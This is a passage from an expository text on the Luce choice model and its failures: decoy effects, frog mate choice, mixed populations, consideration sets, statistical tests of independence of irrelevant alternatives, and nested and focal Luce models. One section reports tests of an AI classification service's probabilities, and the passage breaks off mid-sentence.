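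*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such effects as ubiquitous and fragile. Lang reviewed 460 assessments of 15 effects from over 40 years of marketing research. He found that most assessments still lack realism, mainly because participants' choices cost them nothing, but that attraction and compromise have the most solid support. The odds ratio can be 2.7 in one format and 0.5 in another, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction for decoys.

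### Frogs with limited information

Animals can show the same pattern without anyone to justify their choices to. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and in 2015 Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan tested them with recordings of three simulated males. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, reanalyses their results:

| Calls on offer | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
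| A and B | 37% | 63% | – | 0.59 |
| B and C | – | 69% | 31% | – |
| A and C | 84% | – | 16% | – |
| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% | 1.96 |
| A and B, with C audible but unavailable | 61% | 39% | – | 1.56 |

Adding C, the least popular call, to the choice between A and B more than tripled the odds of A to B and raised A's share from 37% to 55%, which violates regularity. The pairwise choices don't fit a single prior either. Multiplying the odds of A to B by the odds of B to C gives odds of A to C of 0.59 × 2.2 = 1.3, but the odds when only A and C were offered were 5.3.

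Lea and Ryan called the choices irrational. In Natenzon's alternative explanation, each call has a fixed value, with B best and C worst, but the frog has only limited information about these values. It compares similar calls more reliably than different ones, and in his fitted model A and C are very similar. Suppose that a frog starts with no idea how the three calls rank, so all six orders are equally likely, and learns only that A is better than C. Three orders remain: B-A-C, A-B-C and A-C-B. A ranks above B in two of them, so the odds that A is better than B are now 2 to 1, although the frog has learned nothing about B.

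When frogs choose among all three calls, Natenzon's model gives probabilities of 57%, 26% and 17%, close to the observed shares. The best model in which frogs maximize a noisy utility gives 48%, 35% and 17%. When he fitted his model without the last row of the table, it predicted that row's 61% and 39%.

The frogs may therefore be rational and have stable preferences, but they still don't have a preference prior, because the prior describes how choices divide and the division between A and B depends on what the frogs can learn from C. The same is largely true of the diner who takes frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good cook. Srivastava and Schrater extend that idea to the attraction and compromise effects, which they explain as reasonable inferences about options from the set in which they appear.

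### Mixed populations

Pooled choices can have changing odds even if nobody's own odds change. Suppose that a population consists of two equal groups with different preference priors over a, b and c:

| | a | b | c | Odds of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's prior | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Second group's prior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pooled choices from {a, b, c} | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
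| Pooled choices from {a, b} | 0.69 | 0.31 | – | 2.3 |

In {a, b}, the first group chooses option a 8/9 of the time and the second chooses it half the time, for an average of 69%. Each group's odds of choosing a over b are the same in both sets, but the pooled odds are about 2.3 in {a, b} and 4.5 in the other set.

The pooled odds change because each group's share of the people choosing a or b depends on whether c is available. When it is, most of the second group chooses c, so the first group makes up 82% of the people who choose a or b. Without c, the rest of the second group also chooses between a and b, at even odds, and the first group's share falls to 50%.

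Here too, the choices from pairs are consistent with a single prior. The pooled odds of a to c are 1 in {a, c}, which agrees with the chain through b, and the three pairs together imply a prior of 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41 for a, b and c. Under that prior, 18% would choose b from the full set, but only 10% do.

A mixture can also reproduce the bus example. Suppose half the commuters have a prior of 0.98 for the car and 0.01 for each bus, and the other half have 0.02 for the car and 0.49 for each bus. The pooled odds of car to red bus are 1.06 when those are the only options, and 2 when the blue bus is added. Every commuter still obeys the choice axiom, including those who prefer buses, who take one 96% of the time when one colour is available and 98% when both are. It is therefore impossible to tell from a city's travel statistics whether Debreu's objection applies to any individual, though repeated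 choices by the same people could settle it.

A mixture of fixed priors can't explain violations of regularity. If adding c never raises anyone's probability of choosing a, it can't raise the average either. The frogs' choices are pooled data from about a hundred females per pair, but no mixture of fixed priors could have raised A's share from 37% to 55% if the same mix of females faced both sets. The same is true of the gambles, where the target's share rose from 14% to 28% when Frederick and colleagues added a decoy. A change in the odds that doesn't violate regularity could come from individuals or from pooling.

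Preferences vary enough within real populations for this to matter. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, cites a study of household milk purchases by Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur, in which a single utility function could explain no more than two-thirds of the observations. She adds that one person may also have several preferences. She cites another study, by Liran Einav and colleagues, in which a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of people across six financial domains.

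The arithmetic is the same for one person with two moods. Someone who has the first group's prior on half of all days and the second group's on the rest will produce pooled odds of 2.3 and 4.5. The prior is stable within each mood but not overall, so an observer who could record the mood would find constant odds within each one.

### Options that go unnoticed

The feasible set in the data may not be the set the person chose from. Suppose a and b have equal weights, but the person notices b only half the time and always chooses a when they don't notice b. The probability of choosing a is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, so an analyst who assumes the person always saw both options will find odds of a over b of 3 instead of 1.

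The error in the observed odds changes with the feasible set. If c also has the same weight and the person always notices it, a gets 1/3 of the choices when b is noticed and 1/2 when it isn't, or 5/12 overall. Because b is noticed only half the time and gets 1/3 of the choices when it is, its overall share is 1/6, and the observed odds of a to b are 2.5. As more options like c join the set, the observed odds fall towards 2. They vary because a gains all of the choices that b loses by going unnoticed in a pair, but only some of them in a larger set. When the person notices b, the odds are 1 in every set, so the preference prior stays the same, and the error comes from a record that counts b as an option even when the person didn't notice it.

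Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) distinguish two versions of the problem in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. Sometimes the dataset omits information that exists, such as which colleges admitted a student, whether a commuter's usual bus was running that day, or which hospitals a doctor offered a patient. In other cases the set exists only in the chooser's mind. Nobody shopping for a computer knows every model on sale, and sales records don't show which ones each shopper knew about. Researchers use the term *consideration set* for the options a person weighs.

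When consideration sets are unknown, an analyst can infer much less about preferences from choices. In {a, b}, if a is always noticed and b is noticed half the time, equal weights produce the same choice frequencies as weights of 3 for a and 1 for b with full attention. Barseghyan and colleagues show what an analyst can still infer when assuming only that everyone considers at least k of the n feasible options. A person who picks the best option they consider can then miss at most n − k better ones, so their choice must be among their n − k + 1 favourites.

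For example, suppose customers choose from apples, bread, cheese and dates, and each considers at least three of them. Someone who takes apples must rank them first or second. If 40% of customers take apples, then at most 60% can rank them third or fourth. But the share who rank apples first could be anything from none to all, because the apple-takers may all have overlooked their favourite, and everyone else may have overlooked the apples. The data limit the possible preferences but don't determine them, which econometricians call *partial identification*.

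An analyst needs more information or stronger assumptions to determine preferences exactly. Barseghyan and colleagues list several that others have used: separate data on what people considered, variables that affect consideration but not preferences and others that affect preferences but not consideration, or an assumption that consideration and preferences are independent. They warn that such assumptions are often implausible because, for example, brand loyalty influences both what people consider and what they like.

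The paper applies its method to the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance. A fairly simple model of preferences fits the data, with little aversion to risk and at least a quarter of households effectively indifferent to it. But the model requires that more than three in four households considered only some of the deductibles on offer. Other economists have explained similar choices with more complicated attitudes to risk. It is hard to tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so the paper calls for efforts to measure directly which options people consider.

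If independent attention were the only problem, regularity would still hold, because an extra option could only take choices away from the others. But options can draw attention to one another. Suppose customers overlook the target half the time on a crowded shelf but always notice it next to a similar, inferior product. With equal weights, the odds of target to competitor would rise from 1/3 to 1. This would look like an attraction effect, even though nobody's preferences had changed. This explanation is plausible for a supermarket, but less so for a laboratory question that lists only two beers.

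### Who faces which set

All the calculations for mixed populations assumed that the same mix of people faced each set, which is often false in records of everyday choices. To see how much this can distort the results, suppose that in the earlier example the second group makes up 80% of the people who face {a, b}, while the first group makes up 80% of those who face {a, b, c}.

| Feasible set | First group | Chose a | Chose b | Chose c | Odds of a to b |
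|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 20% | 58% | 42% | – | 1.4 |
| {a, b, c} | 80% | 66% | 10% | 24% | 6.6 |

The pooled odds now differ by a factor of nearly five, compared with two when both sets had an even mix. The share choosing a also rises when c is added. Selection can therefore produce an apparent violation of regularity even when everyone has a fixed prior, whereas a stable mixture can't.

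Selection is likely wherever someone chooses the feasible set for a reason. Students apply to colleges they would like to attend, so the offers they hold already reflect their preferences. In the insurance data, some households may have ruled out high deductibles because they couldn't have paid them after an accident. Even an accurate record of which options were available doesn't solve this problem, since the set carries information about the person.

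Frederick and colleagues assigned participants at random, so the groups that saw a decoy differed only by chance from those that didn't, and selection can't explain the doubled odds in their numerical questions. But random assignment doesn't remove the mixture, so the two groups above would still have pooled odds of 2.3 and 4.5.

### Changes between occasions

A person's weights can also change over time. Suppose someone starts with weights of 3 for bread, 2 for cheese and 1 for dates, then comes to like dates as much as cheese. If the shop offers {cheese, dates} in January, before the change, and {bread, cheese, dates} in February, after it, the odds of cheese to dates fall from 2:1 to 1:1. An analyst who ignores when the choices were made could conclude that the presence of bread makes dates more attractive.

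Mixing up the order of the sets removes nearly all of the false effect. If the shop offers both sets equally often in both months, the pooled odds are 1.40 without bread and 1.37 with it. They differ slightly because the two months form a mixture, like two groups of people. The pooled odds still don't match the odds in either month. The person had one prior in January and a different one in February, so whether their prior was stable depends on the period in question.

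Fatigue also changes the odds, by making choices noisier. In the softmax model of choice under time pressure, doubling the noise halves the log-odds if there is no initial bias, so odds of 9 become 3. A tired participant will therefore seem to have weaker preferences. If the experimenter leaves the largest sets until last, this shift toward even odds will look like an effect of set size. But if large sets are themselves tiring, the set does affect the odds, and changing the order of the sets won't make the odds constant.

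Drift is hard to detect from only two choices. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again after two weeks, without the decoys. Excluding the few cases where a student had first picked the decoy, 109 of 541 answers changed, or one in five. Some of these changes were due to the decoy, since 69 moved away from the target when the decoy was removed and 40 moved towards it. The rest need not mean that tastes had shifted, because someone with a stable prior who picks their favourite 89% of the time will also give different answers on two occasions about one time in five.

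Asking the same people twice avoids mixing populations, but their second answer may depend on their first. When Huber and colleagues compared the same students' answers with and without decoys, the decoys raised the target's share by only 3 percentage points, against 9 points between different groups of students. They suspected that memory reduced the effect because some students repeated their earlier answers.

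Earlier feasible sets can influence later choices even if the person doesn't remember any particular answer. Lang's review includes the *background contrast effect*, which Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. People who have just seen products for which extra quality is expensive use that price as a comparison in the next decision, so a smaller price for the same improvement looks like a bargain. Two people with the same tastes and the same options can therefore have different odds of choosing a given option because of what each saw before.

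## Testing whether the odds really differ

A researcher has to check whether chance alone could have produced a difference in odds before looking for a decoy or a mixed population. In the lunch data with 70 choices of apples and 30 of dates from {apples, dates}, the log-odds from apples to cheese to dates and back to apples add up to 0.54. With unlimited data, a preference prior would give 0.

The variances of these three log-odds add up to 0.075 + 0.050 + 0.048 = 0.173, so the gap of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.42, which gives z = 0.54/0.42 = 1.3. If the person has a preference prior, z is approximately standard normal, and a value at least this far from 0 occurs about one time in five. These 280 choices are therefore weak evidence against a prior.

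With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, the gap would still be 0.54, but its standard error would fall to 0.13 and z would rise to 4.1. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 20,000 tries.

The same calculation works for two alternatives that appear together in two sets. The 80 extra choices from {apples, cheese} gave odds of 3, compared with 2 when bread was also available. The log of that odds ratio is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.38, so z is only 1.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 1.5 at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 480 choices each from a pair and a set of three, if all the alternatives are equally popular. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.1 takes about 8,600 from each. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) report in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that Luce made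 a rough calculation of this kind in his 1959 book, and that it seemed to require thousands of observations.

### Testing all the cycles at once

Most datasets contain more than one cycle. A likelihood-ratio test handles them together by comparing two descriptions of the data: the best-fitting Luce model, and a model that lets each feasible set have whatever choice probabilities fit it best. The second always fits at least as well, because it reproduces the observed shares exactly. For the lunch data, the counts are:

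| Feasible set | Observed | Expected under the Luce model |
|---|---|---|
| {apples, bread, cheese} | 40, 30, 20 | 36.8, 30.0, 23.2 |
| {cheese, dates} | 60, 30 | 56.8, 33.2 |
| {apples, dates} | 70, 30 | 73.2, 26.8 |

The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, which works out as

G² = 2 Σ observed × log(observed/expected).

Here it is 1.70, close to the square of the z above (1.68). Pearson's older statistic, which sums (observed − expected)²/expected, gives 1.69.

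To judge whether G² is too large, the researcher compares it with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of free probabilities minus the number of free weights. The lunch data have one degree of freedom. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues' formula uses the same subtraction to count the independent cycle equations. The two counts match because the cycle equations are the only constraints the Luce model places on the shares. If the true probabilities satisfy these equations, the observed log-odds deviate from them only by chance. With enough data, G² then behaves like a sum of squared standard normal variables, one for each independent equation, which is how a chi-square distribution is defined. With one degree of freedom the 5% cutoff is 3.84, so a G² of 1.70 is not unusually large. Offering every pair from ten alternatives gives 36 independent equations and a cutoff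 of 51.

The chi-square distribution is only a large-sample approximation, and it can be poor if many counts are small. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a test that keeps the rate of false alarms below the chosen level α in samples of any size. The researcher splits the data in two, estimates the unrestricted probabilities from the first half, and fits the restricted model to the second. The test rejects the restricted model if the log-likelihood of the second half is higher under the unrestricted probabilities and twice the difference exceeds 2 log(1/α), which is 5.99 at the 5% level however many equations there are. The test is less able to detect real differences when each set has only a few choices, because the probabilities estimated from the first half then predict the second half badly.

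### Removing an alternative and estimating again

Economists more often use a test that Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984. It estimates the model from all the data, removes one or more alternatives along with the choices of them, and estimates the model again. Under constant odds, both estimates aim at the same values and the second is merely less precise. If δ is the difference between them, the test statistic for a single parameter is

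H = δ² / (variance of the second estimate − variance of the first).

Suppose we remove dates from the lunch data. Then only the set with bread gives information about apples and cheese, so the estimated log-odds are log 2 = 0.693, with variance 0.075. Least squares on all the data gave odds of 1.58, or log-odds of 0.459, with variance 0.042. The difference is 0.234, and H = 0.234²/0.033, or about 1.7. In this example, the test is the cycle test in another form. But removing bread would not change the estimates for the other three foods, because bread appears in only one set, so there would be no difference to test. Seshadri and Ugander stress that the procedure checks only whether removing a particular item changes the fitted weights, so it is not a general test of constant odds.

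In a typical application everyone faces the same feasible set, and the model makes the log-odds depend on characteristics such as age or income. The test compares the estimated effects of those characteristics before and after removing an alternative. If the model didn't include any characteristics, removing an alternative would change nothing, because the odds among the rest would be ratios of counts. A rejection may therefore mean only that the assumed formula for the effect of age or income is wrong. A post by Statistical Horizons concludes that any such test will depend critically on how the analyst parameterizes the model.

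The test also has a technical fault, because H can come out negative. Adding valid data can't make an efficient estimate less precise, so the variance in the denominator, and therefore H, should be positive. In *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, Vijverberg (2011) collected 433 results from 276 published studies that had applied the test. Of the values reported, 16.2% were negative. Most authors took a negative value as support for constant odds, as Hausman and McFadden had suggested.

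Vijverberg traces the problem to the usual formula for the variance of the second estimate, which treats the people who chose one of the remaining alternatives as a fixed group, although chance partly determines who is in it. Subtracting the other variance can then leave a negative number. In his simulations, the chi-square distribution described the usual statistic poorly even with 100,000 observations. Computing both variances from the full model keeps the difference positive and brings the statistic close to its chi-square distribution, although this corrected version has little power for some kinds of data. The two versions often disagree. Among simulated samples of 1,000 in which constant odds failed and the corrected version detected it, the usual version, adjusted to have the right rate of false alarms, detected it in only about 11%.

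Other tests of the same kind have done no better. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three most discussed. By Seshadri and Ugander's account, they found that the tests often rejected data generated with constant odds, even in extremely large samples, and often passed data generated without them. Fok and Paap (2019) propose two replacements, based on the fact that choices between any two alternatives follow a simple two-way model under the Luce model. In their simulations, the better of the two had the correct rate of false alarms.

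### How much data a general test needs

Even a perfect test would leave some of the difficulty. Seshadri and Ugander prove a lower bound on the number of choices any test needs to detect every departure from constant odds above a given size. They measure a departure by δ, the largest difference in the probability of any event between the true choices and the closest Luce model. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the Hausman–McFadden test.) The bound depends on d, the sum of the sizes of all the feasible sets, and on the cycles the sets form.

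| Sets offered, for n alternatives | d | The bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Every set | n2ⁿ⁻¹ | √(n2ⁿ) / [(log n)^(5/2) δ²] |
| Every pair | n(n − 1) | n/δ² |
| A single ring of pairs | 2n | 1/δ² or less |

If the researcher tests every feasible set, going from 10 alternatives to 20 multiplies the bound by about 23, and going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by another 860. If the researcher tests only pairs, doubling the number of alternatives just doubles the bound. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the table shows how requirements grow but can't be used to calculate a sample size.

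The proof starts from a chooser who picks every alternative equally often, then tilts the choices around cycles. For example, the chooser might take apples over bread, bread over cheese, and cheese over apples 55% of the time each, or the reverse. Each food is still chosen the same number of times on average, and the Luce model uses only those totals. When the direction of the tilt is unknown, a single choice from this cycle reveals nothing, because apples over bread is as likely overall as bread over apples. Detecting a tilt requires at least two choices from the same cycle. With d possible combinations of set and choice, such repeats are rare until the number of choices approaches √d.

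The likelihood-ratio test needs far more choices than this, on the order of d, because it has to estimate the probabilities in every set. When Seshadri and Ugander wrote, nobody had found a general test that came close to the bound. For data on pairs, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) concludes that the model can be tested under conditions similar to those needed to estimate its weights.

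The test works well on a ring because a ring has only one cycle. Suppose N choices are spread evenly over a ring of n pairs, and every log-odds is off by a small amount ε in the same direction. The gap around the ring is nε and its standard error is about 2n/√N, so z is ε√N/2 for a ring of any size. Seshadri and Ugander's formula implies that larger rings are easier to test, which they attribute to a loose step in the proof. They suggest a ring to experimenters who can collect only a few observations. However, if the error is confined to one pair, z falls to ε√N/(2n), so a large ring is a poor way to look for a single decoy.

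These bounds all concern the worst case. A researcher who suspects that one product acts as a decoy can test a single odds ratio and ignore the other ways choices might depart from the model.

### When a test does not reject

In the lunch data, a test at the 5% level does not reject constant odds. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.28 to 1.35, which puts the product of the odds around the cycle between 0.76 and 3.9. The data are therefore consistent with a preference prior, but also with a chooser for whom the two chains disagree by a factor of nearly four. With ten times as many choices, the interval for the product would run from 1.3 to 2.2.

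Published work often skips this step. *Health Uninsurance in rural America* reports a Hausman–McFadden statistic of 1.44 with five degrees of freedom. If the odds were constant, chance alone would produce a larger value 92% of the time. The article concludes that no unobserved factors link the choices and that the logit model "is justified". But its two estimates of the effect of a college degree on the log-odds were −17.1 and −7.9, which differ by a factor of about 10,000 in the odds. This difference is statistically insignificant only because its standard error is so large (7.1). The data are too imprecise to show whether the odds are constant.

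A non-rejection also applies only to the feasible sets in the data. A test on pairs doesn't show whether the same odds hold in sets of three, and if the sets form no cycle, G² is always 0, so the test cannot reject.

### Separating a prior from a cyclic residual

A z-value depends on both the size of a departure and the amount of data. A method called HodgeRank measures only the size. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat the log-odds as flows along the links of the comparison graph and split them into two parts. Unweighted least squares finds the first part, which consists of differences between scores and so fits a preference prior exactly. The second part is the remainder, which circulates around cycles.

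With three items, the calculation takes one step: divide the total around the cycle by three and subtract the result from each link.

| Log-odds | Observed | Part that fits a prior | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples to cheese | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Cheese to dates | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Dates to apples | −0.85 | −1.03 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 1.58 and 0.10, add up to the 1.68 of the observed log-odds. The cyclic part is about 6% of the total, and would still be 6% with ten times the data if the odds stayed the same. If someone instead chose apples over cheese, cheese over dates, and dates over apples, each with odds of 2, the log-odds would be 0.69 on every link, the three scores would be equal, and the cyclic part would be 100% of the total.

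Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to one on exchange rates. If the lunch odds were exchange rates among three currencies, a trader who went once around the cycle would end up with 2 × 2 × 3/7 = 1.71 times the starting sum. Consistent prices for the currencies exist only if no such profit is possible.

In larger graphs, they divide the cyclic part again, into a component that circulates around triangles and one that circulates only around longer loops. Their example is a crowd of gourmets who may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is then local, and the ranking is still reliable for foods it places far apart. In a ring of six foods where only neighbours have been compared, there are no triangles, so any inconsistency runs around the whole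 loop.

The method has two limitations for testing a preference prior. First, it starts from one number per pair. Averaging the odds of apples to cheese over sets with and without bread removes the difference that would show the odds aren't constant, so each set needs its own link. Second, chance inflates the residual. In the lunch data the squared gap is 0.29, but sampling error alone would make it 0.17 on average. Subtracting this leaves 0.12, or a gap of about 0.34 instead of 0.54.

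Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but Singh and Davidov (2024) note that they gave no formal procedure for using it. In *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, Singh and Davidov supply one for data in which each comparison yields a continuous measurement. They weight each squared residual by the number of comparisons and add the results. If the ranking scores fit, this sum behaves in large samples like a weighted sum of squared normal variables, one for each independent cycle. Similarly, weighting the squared lunch residuals by the reciprocals of their variances and adding them gives 1.68, the square of the original z.

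### Many tests at once

Suppose the lunch data include the 80 choices from {apples, cheese}. We then have three estimates of the odds of apples to cheese: 3 from the pair, 2 from the set with bread, and 1.17 from the chain through dates. Comparing the first with the last gives z = 2.3, which chance alone would exceed only 2% of the time. But that percentage is too low if a researcher reports this comparison because it is the largest of three, since any of the three could have been large by chance. The likelihood-ratio test for both independent equations together gives 5.5 with two degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed about 6% of the time.

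A simple remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With three tests at an overall level of 5%, each needs a p-value below about 1.7%, so the 2% result narrowly misses significance. This correction works well if one departure is large. If there are many small departures, it works better to add up the test statistics and their degrees of freedom and do a single test.

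Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, used both a Bonferroni correction and a summed statistic. They showed people a picture of a target food and asked which of three or four others was most similar to it. In the first survey, 207 participants answered pairs of questions with the same target and two shared options, and the researchers chose the third option in each question to shift the odds between those two. In one pair, the shared options were a kiwi and a raspberry. More people chose the kiwi when the third option was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a green pear. The analysis included 19 pairs of questions, and an independent 5% test on each would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the odds never changed. The smallest p-value was 0.0005, below the Bonferroni threshold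 of 0.0026, and the summed statistic gave a p-value of 0.000015. In a second survey with 100 randomly assembled groups of questions, both methods again rejected constant odds.

A Bayesian check simulates new datasets from plausible weights and calculates the fraction that fit worse than the real one. On the first survey, this fraction was 0.041 for the summed statistic, a much weaker result. In the paper's simulations, the check needed larger departures from the null hypothesis than the chi-square test did to reject it.

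Corrêa and colleagues also estimated the size of the departures by letting each item's log-weight vary at random from one set to another. In the first survey, the standard deviation of this variation was 0.29, against 2.1 for the differences between items. The set therefore typically changed the odds between two items by a factor of about 1.5, while the weights of two items typically differed by a factor of about 20. The random survey gave nearly the same ratio, which suggests that departures also occur in questions that weren't designed to produce them.

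They attribute the departures to context because their test found no evidence of a mixed population, which could also have caused the departures. The test initially rejected a uniform population (p = 0.03), but no longer did so after they removed one outlying participant (p = 0.27). Failing to reject a uniform population doesn't show that the population is uniform, just as failing to reject constant odds doesn't show that the odds are constant, so a mixture remains possible.

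### Statistical and practical importance

With ten times the lunch data, the evidence against a preference prior would be overwhelming, but the fitted prior would still predict every choice share to within 3.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a shop deciding how much cheese to order, but a psychologist testing whether the person's odds are constant would have to conclude that they are not.

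Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, had enough data to make this distinction clearly. They tested Jev, a commercial AI service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. A bank might use such a service to sort customers' messages by topic. In nearly 300,000 calls, they compared the log-odds of the correct answer against its strongest rival, with and without other options on the list.

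Identical calls to Jev don't always return the same probabilities, so Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice and used the differences between repeats to estimate the noise. They subtracted the noise from the squared shift, as in the correction to the lunch residual above. Adding one option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the option and the dataset. All ten main tests were significant under *Holm's method*, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on.

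Adding an option that resembled the correct answer changed the log-odds by only 0.008 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.035. The typical shift for an individual message was much larger, about 0.3, but the average was small because the log-odds rose for some messages and fell for others.

The shifts hardly matter to a user who only wants the most probable answer. On the banking messages, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed the top answer in 5% to 6% of cases and barely changed accuracy. The shifts matter more to a user who acts only when a probability exceeds some threshold. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds changes a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction. With 255 options on the list, the typical shift was about 1, which would change the same probability to 0.46 or 0.86.

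To show that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Rajput and colleagues did this for unrelated questions sent in the same call. They set a margin of 0.02 for the average change in the probability of the correct answer, and every 90% interval lay within 0.0013 of zero. The lunch data could pass such a test only if the margin allowed the two chains to differ by a factor of more than three.

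## What can be recovered when the odds differ

Statistical software returns one set of weights whether or not the odds are constant. The commuter in the bus example drives half the time whether the alternative is a red bus, a blue bus, or both, so no preference prior fits these choices. If an analyst estimates one anyway, the weights depend on which sets the analyst observed.

### The closest single prior

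With unlimited data, maximum likelihood settles on the weights that maximize

Σ w(M) Σ P(a, M) log [v(a)/V(M)],

where the outer sum runs over feasible sets, the inner sum runs over the members of each set, and w(M) is the share of all choices that came from M. This is the same as minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones, with each set weighted by w(M). If the person has a preference prior, it makes every divergence zero and the weighting doesn't matter. Otherwise a better fit in one set means a worse fit in another, and w(M) determines the compromise.

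For the commuter, give each bus a weight of 1 and the car a weight of x. Suppose that a share t of the choices comes from the full set and that the rest divide evenly between {car, red bus} and {car, blue bus}. The best weights make the expected and actual totals equal, and the car gets half the choices in every set, so

(1 − t) x/(x + 1) + t x/(x + 2) = 1/2,

which simplifies to x² + (1 − 2t)x − 2 = 0.

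| Share of choices from the full set | Odds of car to either bus | Fitted prior (car, red bus, blue bus) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Half | 1.41 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.87 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 |
| All | 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |

The even mix predicts that the commuter drives 59% of the time when one bus is running and 41% when both are. The commuter actually drives 50% of the time in both cases. More data would only shrink the standard error around odds of 1.41, which are not the commuter's odds in any set. Two researchers who studied the same commuter with different designs could each be confident of a different prior.

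A fitted prior can still summarize choices well when they come from sets like the ones in the data. A city that always runs both buses can fit a prior to choices from the full set and predict its traffic perfectly. But if the city withdraws the blue bus, the same prior predicts that the commuter will drive two-thirds of the time.

### Groups of similar alternatives

The *nested logit* model sorts alternatives into groups and keeps the odds constant within each group. For an alternative a in group G,

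P(a, M) = [v(a) / V(G ∩ M)] × [V(G ∩ M)^λ / Σ V(H ∩ M)^λ],

where G ∩ M contains the feasible members of G and the sum runs over all groups H with a feasible member. The second factor is the probability of choosing from the group at all, and the first divides that probability among its members. With λ = 1 this is the Luce model. As λ approaches 0, extra members add almost nothing to a group's appeal, which is the case for the two buses. (Each group can also have its own λ.)

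The model replaces the single prior over all alternatives with an ordinary preference prior within each group and a rule for competition between groups. In the earlier example of a partly similar alternative, after the tram opened, 44% of commuters chose the car, 26% the bus and 30% the tram. If the bus and tram form a group and the bus has a weight of 1, the tram's weight is 30/26, or 1.15, and λ is 0.31. The model then predicts that 51% of commuters would choose the tram if the bus stopped running, which the city could check.

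Estimating λ usually requires both sets where several members of a group compete with an outsider and sets where only one does. Pairs alone can identify λ only if the group's members differ in popularity, because the odds then violate Luce's product rule. For example, if λ = 0.5 and people choosing between the tram and the bus pick the tram four times as often, the tram's odds against the car are only twice the bus's.

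A weakness of nested logit is that somebody has to choose the groups. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the number of statistical tests needed to discover them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of alternatives. Nested logit with λ between 0 and 1 also obeys regularity, so it can't describe a decoy that raises the target's share.

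### Alternatives that stand out

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2019), in *The Focal Luce Model*, allow for such increases by letting some alternatives in each set attract extra attention. Their formula is

P(a, M) = v(a)[1 + δ(M) f(a, M)] / Σ v(b)[1 + δ(M) f(b, M)],

where f is 1 for an alternative that is *focal* in M and 0 for any other, and δ(M) is the size of the advantage. Odds stay constant between two focal alternatives and between two that aren't focal. The weights v, scaled to sum to 1, are the preference prior that the person would follow if nothing stood out.

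They illustrate the model with a compromise effect that Simonson and Tversky found in 1992. People split evenly between a basic camera and a mid-priced one. When a top model was added, 22% chose the basic camera, 57% the mid-priced one and 21% the top model. If only the mid-priced camera is focal in the larger set, it has the same weight as the basic one, and 1 + δ is 57/22, or about 2.6. The top model's weight is 21/22 of the basic camera's, so the prior is nearly even across all three.

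The same shares could also arise if the top model were focal too. Its true weight would then be only 0.37 of the basic camera's, and the prior would be 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the model assumes no distortion in pairs, offering the basic and top cameras as a pair would distinguish between the two explanations. Under that assumption, an analyst can recover the prior by chaining odds from pairs and then identify what stands out in larger sets.

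The recovery relies mostly on the assumption about pairs. Kovach and Tserenjigmid defend it by arguing that choosing between two things is easier than choosing among many. It can be tested, since the pairs must satisfy the product rule, and the túngara frogs' choices violate that rule. In any set of three, at least two alternatives must also keep the odds they had as a pair.

Because δ and the focal alternatives can change freely from set to set, the model predicts little about an unobserved large set. In *The Alternative-Dependent Focal Luce Model*, Liu instead attaches the advantage to the alternative, so the advantage is the same size in every set where that alternative is focal. In *The Focal Multinomial Logit Model*, Guan, Nip and colleagues (2026) concentrate on focal sets defined by a threshold.

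Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, attribute changes in odds to the order in which a person considers the alternatives. The person takes the first one with its Luce probability μ, moves on to the next if they don't take it, and may leave with nothing. If apples come before bread, which comes before cheese, the probabilities are

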